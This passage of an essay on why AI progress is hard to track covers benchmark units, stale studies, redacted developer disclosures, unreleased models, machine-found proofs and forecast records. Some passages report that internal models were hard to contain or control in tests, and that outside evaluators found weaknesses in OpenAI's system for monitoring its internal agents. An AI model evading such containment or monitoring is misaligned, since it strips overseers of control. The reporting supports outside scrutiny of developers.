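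The index can't show which scale is right, because its units depend on the curve in the formula above. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Researchers also write new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. Lewis points out that many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers began training models for such work. If those tests separate models more finely than older tests do, they could make steady progress look like acceleration.

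Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. That fits Lewis's explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's own equally well, that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's setup. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

Lewis seems right about the units. If so, nobody can establish that AI has become twice as capable, or that capability in general is growing exponentially, because a change of scale can turn any rising curve into a straight line. A doubling time of 3.6 months describes task time horizons, and forecasts based on it apply only to those horizons.

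Analysts can answer many of their questions without a scale that has equal units. Changing the scale doesn't alter which model scores higher, or how often a model completes a particular kind of job. Hours of work also matter directly to an employer who pays for them.

Relabelling an index's scale also leaves the time gap between models unchanged. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days earlier, so Moonshot was a little over four months behind. Measurement error makes this gap uncertain, and it ranges from about three to seven months across Kimi K3's 90% interval.

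## Outdated studies and undisclosed models

Even an accurate test doesn't help people who haven't seen the results. Step 3 of the argument gives two reasons why analysts' picture of AI is poor: studies describe superseded models by the time they are published, and developers have stronger models that they have not released. Analysts can do much more about the publication delay than about the secrecy.

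### How old the tested models are

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested language models against one another or against a standard. The newest model in each publication had a median age of 474 days, more than 15 months. At the recent rate, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rises about 18 points in that time, which is the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

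| Year | Median age of newest model, days | Minimum age in the oldest tenth, days | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 365 | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 | 654 | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 | 996 | 92% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 | 1,295 | 97% |

Part of the rise after 2023 was inevitable. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few papers in 2023 could have tested a chatbot more than a year old. Between 2025 and 2026 the median age fell slightly, but a larger share of the publications appeared after the release of a successor to the model they tested. When developers replace their models sooner, a delay of the same length is more likely to leave a study out of date.

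The sample isn't random. Nearly all the publications from 2023 and 2024 came from four earlier reviews with a strong medical slant, while nearly all those from 2026 came from Gabashvili's own searches. But other audits also found long delays. Gabashvili cites Kim and colleagues, who found a median delay of 14.2 months in 5,343 medical publications. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), which covers only 40 hand-picked records, reports a delay of about nine months.

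Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. Among the 545 journal articles for which Gabashvili had usable submission dates, the median model was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Of the articles published after a successor model's release, 81% had also been submitted after it. Preprints, which authors post without waiting for review, had a median model age of 218 days. Complicated studies did not use noticeably older models than simple ones. Papers seldom report when the work began, so Gabashvili could not tell whether the research was slow or had started late with an old model.

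### From one model to "AI"

Studies become outdated with age, but researchers also often test a weak model when a stronger one is available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It then used Epoch AI's index to compare the best model in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test. The median gap was about 10.5 points, or nine months of progress at the recent rate, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Publication delay cannot explain this gap, which already existed when the models were tested. Some researchers had chosen a smaller model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the larger GPT-4o was already available.

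The true gap may be smaller. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only about 3.5 points, or three months. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models.

A model's name may not identify which version researchers tested. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, accept that "GPT-4" in their review of mental health studies may refer to versions that behave differently. The release table in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) lists four releases in the GPT-4 family, from early 2023 to the second quarter of 2025.

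A model's settings also affect its performance, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of the full papers they checked on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. Small losses from several settings can add up to a large one. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5% and the losses multiply, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its performance. At 10% each, it keeps 39%. Real losses are not independent like this, because one good setting can partly make up for a bad one.

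A reader can allow for all of this only if the paper makes clear that its conclusion is about a particular model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts, give or take about five points, state their conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. They describe an invented but typical case. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and clinical guidance and policy papers then repeat the claim. Their readers can't tell that the evidence concerns one small model, even though nobody has lied.

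The original finding that GPT-4o mini got those cases wrong under those conditions will always be true. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* recommends keeping such historical measurements separate from inferences about the present. A 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence about what happened in a particular hospital, while a 20-day-old study can already mislead if it draws conclusions about "AI" without specifying the system.

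### A slowdown measured in 2025

A well-known trial of programmers shows how one part of a result can go out of date while another remains useful. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could do with AI tools. The developers mostly used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time. METR published the trial that July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, less than five months after Sonnet 3.7 came out, which was quick by academic standards.

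The slowdown was soon no longer a guide to current tools. Sonnet 3.7 had a task time horizon of about an hour, compared with 27 hours for the best public model in November 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described new data on how AI "accelerates software developers".

People kept citing the other part of the result, that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in *wunan's shortform* used it to question a report in which heavy users of a newer model reported a median twofold speed-up. METR (2026) raised the same concern in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. This use is easier to defend, because the finding is about people's judgement, which better models don't obviously improve.

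The developers in the trial thought that a task which would have taken 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 with it, but it had really taken 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the users of the newer model made the same error, AI really made them about 1.3 times as fast. The trial is a good reason to doubt the size of self-reported speed-ups, but it doesn't support the conclusion that AI still slows programmers down.

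If the trial had found a speed-up, that finding would be more likely to still hold, since later tools could presumably do at least as much. Anyone citing a failure as evidence about current models needs either a new test or a reason to think its cause remains.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Up-to-date evidence can also be incomplete. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment a week later, on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort was equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used in training. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

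METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

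METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

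Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR writes that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold progress back. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing.

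What Anthropic did allow METR to publish was still informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of internal models rule out this reading. In this case, undisclosed models affected both the estimated trend and the estimate of what the best model could do.

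Redaction can also make an estimate sound more certain. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

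The estimate lost some of its qualifications before it reached the public, much as medical findings do. In its summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely progress on those tasks reflects progress in the wider world.

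### Models that the public has not seen

METR had scores for some internal models, but the public knows about others only from what employees tell reporters. The 24 November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

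Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, so such models probably exist and probably worry the people who work on them. It is much less clear how far ahead they are. To place a model on a trend, an analyst must know what it did and when, and the description "far more powerful" gives neither. An employee might reasonably use that phrase for a model three months ahead of the best public one or for a model six months ahead. At the recent pace, the first would have a task time horizon about 1.8 times as long as the public model's, and the second about 3.2 times as long.

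Developers give two main reasons for secrecy: competition and safety. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Details of how Anthropic trains its models would help its rivals, so the company may plausibly keep them secret to avoid fueling a race between developers, to protect its commercial lead, or both. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributes. Withholding a model also needs a different justification from withholding information about it. A developer could refuse to release a dangerous model and still publish its test results, although these would show rivals what is achievable.

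### Insiders and outsiders

Publication delay affects everyone who relies on published studies, including the developers' own staff. An Anthropic engineer who wants to know how AI changes the work of hospital doctors has to wait for the same journals as the doctors do. Readers willing to make the effort can often get around the delay by running their own tests. A hospital that doubts a two-year-old study, for example, can try a current public model on its own past cases within days, though it cannot try an undisclosed model at any price.

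Outsiders also find it harder to correct for secrecy than for a study's age. An analyst who knows the date of a study and the rate of progress can estimate how much has changed since. To allow for internal models, the analyst would have to guess how far ahead of public models they are, and that may differ between developers and from month to month.

People in the AI industry can also be outsiders, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff are at each other's companies. Cotra works at METR, but she did not see the unredacted version of her colleagues' report, so she had to guess at their reasons like any other reader.

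Insiders may not know what their evidence means either. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it. Publishing everything would let outsiders join the discussion of what it means, but probably wouldn't settle the question.

### Wider access, on the developers' terms

Secrecy has increased in some ways, but Anthropic has also shared unpublished information with METR, an outside evaluator. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed the evaluators both redacted and unredacted drafts. By May 2026, METR had reviewed a later risk report and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) received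 the company's scores on 212 benchmarks and its answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a staff member, and had ten working days to test the model with its reasoning visible. The eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn gave METR a far more detailed view than any of this earlier access.

Other companies have also opened up to outside evaluators. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use.

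Developers also publish more about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its chart marks both the date staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and the date the model was released, so outsiders can at least learn afterwards that they were behind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in August, and notes that this meant another 186 pages to read.

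All this access depends on the developers' consent. Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 tests. Partway through the autumn assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability improvements and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR has the right to disclose that a company has redacted its findings, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

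## When results arrive before explanations

Even if developers published everything they had, people might be unable to explain it. Step 4 of the argument is that models produce results faster than people can explain them. Mathematics is the best test case, because a computer can determine whether a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. In most other fields, people who cannot explain a result also have reason to doubt it.

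### True, checked and understood

Add up the odd numbers, starting from 1, and the total is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A pupil may know this only because a reliable teacher said so. Another pupil can follow a proof. Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and

*n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)²

so the pattern never stops. A pupil who draws the totals as squares of dots can also see why. Adding an L-shaped border to a square makes the next larger square, and each border needs two more dots than the last. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means getting it to "fit in your brain". Someone who has managed that can work out the result again from the underlying idea. The pupil with the picture could do this. The pupil who only checked the algebra might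 not.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that for most of history, people had to grasp the ideas that made a theorem true to prove it. Computers began to change this long before modern AI. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that challenges like this proof moved mathematical standards closer to those of the natural sciences, which accept well-run experiments as well as theory.

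### Seventeen million lines of proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, would limit the error in that estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of that number. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The hypothesis says that every point where this function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from a known series at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

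On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. He released a four-page note and the code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge put the length of the proof at over 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), which would take almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day.

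The computers needed less than a day. On 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- The statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
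- Several independent programs accept every step of the proof.

Having several checkers matters because any one of them might contain a bug. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean itself had a soundness bug, the kind that could let it accept a false proof. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one of these two checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

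People still had to read the statement of the theorem, because a computer can confirm that the code proves a statement but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state the main results. The line for the original hypothesis comes from Mathlib, where experts had already examined it. Alpöge's release also contains new statements of a more general version, which covers primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. In two of these statements, a "less than" sign excludes real zeros that would make the claim false, so nobody could have proved them with "less than or equal to" instead.

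So people can know that the hypothesis is true after understanding about twenty lines. Nobody has read all 17 million lines, and nobody can yet explain why it is true in a way that a person could grasp. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge himself knows more than this might suggest. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another where combining two ideas seemed possible. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end. He also expects mathematicians will be able to simplify the proof substantially. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it, according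 to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. VandeHei thinks a full understanding could take years.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. Mathematicians value proofs because they give a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, anyone with the right training can check a proof alone. With a proof of 17 million lines, even an expert has to trust the checking programs.

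"Empty triumph" goes too far, though they are right that something is missing. Many theorems in number theory that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer need that assumption. A readable proof is also not always better evidence. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted someone else's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, developed without AI. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that within hours, readers using several AI models had found problems in it.

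### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

Six weeks earlier, mathematicians had faced a different problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than they could read. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fell into 372 families of results, and that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

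None of those three came with Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena, but the code doesn't always formally prove the main result. The post, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise. Even where the code states the right theorem, readers need to test AI-written code before relying on it, according to Xena, and in many cases nobody had done so systematically by mid-November.

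McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and checked that they were internally consistent, adding "not that I understood any of them". One person with a computer can do this useful check, but explaining the proofs takes specialists in every field they cover.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from early December 2026, djbinder measured how quickly such results are arriving. The post ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians' interest in a problem shows in frequent mentions, but this ranking also favours old problems and large fields. In the previous six months, 32 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The count does not record whether anyone has explained the solutions.

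Thirty-two problems in six months is about one every six days. If a group of specialists needed two weeks to understand each solution, three groups could keep up. At that rate, one group would need about 14 years to understand the 372 families that OpenAI released in a day. More groups would shorten this, but they aren't interchangeable, because an expert on prime numbers may not be able to help with a proof about fluids.

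The Fields medallist Terence Tao had predicted such a backlog in August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use the result, and settling it into the textbooks, often with a better proof. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so Tao expected unexplained proofs to pile up, a problem he called "proof indigestion". He also warned, three months before the Riemann proof arrived, that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain.

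### When people caught up quickly

Some AI results have needed very little time. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a point such as (*x*, *y*, *z*) into a new point using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. It had been open for 87 years when Alpöge announced in July 2026 that Anthropic's model Fable, working alone, had found a counterexample, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

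Checking a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes one calculation of the determinant and two substitutions, which show that the map sends two different points to the same place and so has no inverse. Anyone who does the calculation can know that the conjecture is false and follow every step, yet still wonder how anybody could have thought of the map. Tao tried to answer that question in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, dated 21 July 2026, the day after the announcement. He called the example extremely quick to verify, but highly unlikely to have been found by brute force.

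Counterexamples are often short, but djbinder found that they made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Readers who digested the counterexamples quickly would still have most of the AI results left to understand.

Specialists have also explained some long proofs quickly. One of the results that OpenAI released in October was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that still implies most of its consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, 13 days after its release. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and another of the experts had pioneered,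 which must have helped. Quanta Magazine presents the proof as an exception among recent AI proofs.

An earlier result about the zeta function followed a similar course. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis to more than 67.25%. Two Anthropic mathematicians verified the argument. Three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the Université de Lorraine, lectured on the result in Bonn to a general mathematical audience.

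How quickly people can explain a proof seems to depend mostly on its length and whether its ideas are already familiar, and the model's capability may matter less. Claude was involved in both the August result, which people could explain within weeks, and the Riemann proof.

### How much an analyst needs to understand

An analyst who wants to know what AI can do needs to understand much less about a proof than a number theorist does. To report that a person working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, the analyst only has to know that the proof is correct, which took a day to establish. Step 4 can therefore be true of mathematics without adding much to the tracking lag.

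Explanations matter when analysts want to use one result to predict the next. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search for chess moves. If that is right, Claude should be able to solve other problems where the difficulty lies in combining known ideas. A proof containing a deep new idea would suggest a broader ability. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the August problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. Zador is not a mathematician and based his comparison on automatic analysis of the text and code, so it is weak evidence about the Riemann proof, and better evidence will have to come from people who understand the argument.

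### Making people explain their results

Mathematicians have always rewarded the first person to prove a theorem, partly because finding a proof usually required understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that this no longer works when machines can produce proofs without anyone gaining that understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", similar to the credit given for solving open problems.

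STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further and changed its rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and both authors and reviewers may use AI. The video makes it harder to submit a paper that nobody has understood, although an author could still read out a script written by a model. Despite these rules, the public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

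According to VandeHei, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that if invention outpaces human understanding, people may need a discipline of "Machine Hermeneutics" to interpret and explain science done by machines. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, originally of scripture. Tao's work on the Jacobian counterexample already fits Clark's description.

AI could do some of this explaining, and it often has to write up its own proofs. In a test that Tao describes, experts judged the correctness and exposition of four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems. On seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. But Tao finds AI writing generally uneven, because it often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through, or even obscures, the new ones.

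He also sees a danger in writing that is too smooth. Human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. An AI that removes these signs may produce text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. Buzzard's description suggests that a better test than smoothness is whether people can rebuild the result afterwards without looking at the text.

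Formalizing more proofs will not by itself supply these explanations. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into languages such as Lean, but fear that a hasty one would probably do "lasting damage".

### Outside mathematics

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A protein's shape, for example, does not follow from a short list of axioms that a computer can check. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in believing what AI tells them when they cannot see how it reached its answer. Philosophers call such systems opaque. Beisbart also asks whether AI can help people understand the world, or only know more about it.

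Opacity is a smaller problem in the Riemann case than with AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows exactly what happened inside Claude, but every step of the finished proof can be checked, so mathematicians can judge whether it is correct without knowing how Claude found it. AlphaFold 2's predictions come with no chain of reasoning to check.

People can still trust AlphaFold 2 because of its record. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high proportion are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this justifies believing the next prediction, at least as a close approximation. After 300 random checks without an error, for example, people can be fairly confident that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time. This is because, if a system gets a proportion *p* of its answers wrong, the chance that *n* randomly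 chosen answers are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

That confidence carries over only to questions like those in the sample. A system that has been right about 300 ordinary proteins may fail on a very unusual one, and a reader with no explanation has little way of telling the two kinds apart. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* predicts a similar problem within mathematics. AI can increasingly guess the answers to very complicated questions without anything resembling a proof, so mathematicians will need rules for citing such guesses responsibly.

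Several of the fields that VandeHei considers beyond comprehension have their own ways of checking results. Engineers can test a chip even if they can't explain why AI arranged its transistors in a particular way, and biologists can make a protein that AI designed and see whether it works. These tests take longer than running a proof checker and give weaker assurance. A correct proof covers every case, but a chip may pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tried.

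People can also learn from results they could not have produced. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer compare a superintelligence to an alien visitor whose knowledge might take people generations to learn. They point out that top chess players now study with programs that easily beat them. A player who tries a program's strange move can see within minutes what happens if the opponent replies differently. A government that adopts an AI's economic plan may wait years for results, and it cannot rerun those years without the plan for comparison.

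An argument that a new AI model is safe to release is harder still to check. Lean could check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true of the model, and the record of earlier models may not apply to a more capable one. If another AI wrote the argument and nobody could follow it, people would be unsure whether the model was safe.

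## How forecasts of AI have fared

If AI forecasters have run into a prediction horizon, they should have started to get questions wrong that they used to answer well, even when forecasting less and less far ahead. They make three kinds of forecasts. Some give the future value of something people already measure, such as a test score. Others give the date of a named event, such as the arrival of the first machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. The rest concern AI's effects on society, such as companies' revenue or public opinion.

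### Test scores

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for June 2025.

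In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 questions that have since come due. The superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score that AI models later reached on the MATH benchmark, and a 7.2% chance to the score they reached on the MMLU benchmark. The experts had given 21.4% and 25%. The participants were much too hopeful about the climate, so they did not underrate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current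 trend.

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had got better at forecasting it. The website AI Digest collected predictions about the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
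| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests scored in per cent, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average, while the scores rose by 40. The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were no more accurate than those of respondents who thought it would take longer.

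The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but probably only because many people had seen o3 before they replied. Cotra, who came third in the survey, registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that, among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than o3's December 2024 score. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures.

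### The task time horizon

METR's task time horizon allows a longer test. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every seven months. Extending that trend from about an hour in March 2025 gives 2.4 hours for November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for that model, which Cotra quotes on her blog Planned Obsolescence, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The seven-month trend therefore gave a prediction horizon of about nine months for someone willing to be wrong by a factor of two.

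Extending the same trend to November 2026 gives about 8 hours, but Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 on their newer tasks. Kwa and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that growth since 2024 was faster, with a doubling time nearer four months. That rate gives about 37 hours, too high by a factor of only 1.4. The data for a good forecast existed, but they covered barely a year, so a cautious analyst had reason to prefer the longer series.

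Many forecasters stayed with the slower trend. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys about AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. It asked what length of task a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

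The same experts' median date for models handling 8-hour tasks was 2030. Even if the length of task models can handle doubled only every seven months, they would reach 8 hours in September 2027, so the experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. If the 80% figure is still about a fifth of the 50% figure, as it was in 2025, the best public model's 80% figure is already above 5 hours. At the recent pace, that figure would pass 8 hours around January 2027.

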